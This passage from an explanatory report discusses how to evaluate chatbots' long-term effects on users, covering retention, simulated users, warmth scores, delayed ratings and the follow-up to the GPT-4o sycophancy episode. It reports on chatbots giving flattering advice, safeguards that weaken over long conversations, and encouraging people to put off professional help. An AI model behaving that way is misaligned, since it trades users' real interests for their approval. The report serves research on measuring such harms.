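| 0.95 | 20 | 6 − 19 × 0.5 = −3.5 |

In a usage log, the third chatbot would look four times as successful as the first. A person who realised that it was doing them more harm than good would do best to delete it, so departures carry some information. But some people may not notice the harm, or may stay because they are lonely, and others leave a good product because it has already given them what they needed. Retention therefore can't settle whether a chatbot is aligned with its users' considered interests, and is best treated as one more outcome to explain.

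### Longer tests and cheaper substitutes

Ibrahim and colleagues propose interactive evaluation, which follows an exchange over many turns, measures its effect on the person, or does both. Researchers would first choose a realistic situation, such as someone turning to a chatbot for emotional support. They would then specify how a behaviour of the model might affect that person, for example by encouraging them to put off seeing a professional, and measure that effect directly. Finally, they would decide how far real people need to take part. Logs of real conversations are the most natural evidence, but causes are easier to establish with controlled trials, which cost more and are more artificial.

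Simulated users are the cheapest option. One language model plays the person and another plays the assistant, so researchers can run many long conversations quickly without exposing anyone to harm. This method is suited to finding problems in the model, such as safeguards that weaken or claims of emotion that appear only after several turns. It is much less suited to studying changes in people, because a simulated user gets bored or dependent only as its designers expect real users to, and long-term studies are meant to find out what real users do. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite evidence that simulations oversimplify marginalised groups.

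Their most practical idea is to use a slow trial with people to show that a behaviour causes a particular harm, and then test new models quickly for that behaviour alone. The warmth scores that Kirk and colleagues gave 100 models come close to such a test, because they required no trial participants and could be compared with the levels of warmth in the month-long trial. A developer could use such a score as an early warning, but would need to check it from time to time, because the trial used a single underlying model and a newer one that is equally warm may affect people differently.

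Another option is for a company to ask people some weeks later how a piece of advice turned out, and to use those delayed ratings in training. Suppose that 80% of people approve of flattering advice at once but only 50% do a month later, while approval of frank advice falls from 65% to 60%. Switching from immediate to delayed ratings would then make training favour frank advice over flattery. No study described here has measured such a reversal.

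Delayed ratings would work only if the company assigned the kinds of advice at random and sought answers from people who had stopped using the product. Questions about results, such as whether the person is speaking to their sister again, would be more informative than another thumbs up. Ibrahim and colleagues list the Decision Regret Scale, an established questionnaire, among possible measures, but people who have come to believe something false may report no regret, as the ratings of Claude suggest.

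Developers have so far changed their tests of models more than their studies of people. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release, add an optional trial phase for interested users, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when live comparisons looked good. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. These steps address the faults the April update exposed, but none requires OpenAI to question the same users over several weeks. In its first account of the episode, the company had promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

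Anthropic's study has the same limitation, because privacy rules restricted the researchers to single conversations. Sharma and colleagues recommend following up with interviews, analysis across several sessions and randomised trials, and suggest that an assistant could occasionally check in with its users. As a simple first version, Anthropic could ask a random sample of people who rate a conversation to rate it again a month later and say what they did with the advice.
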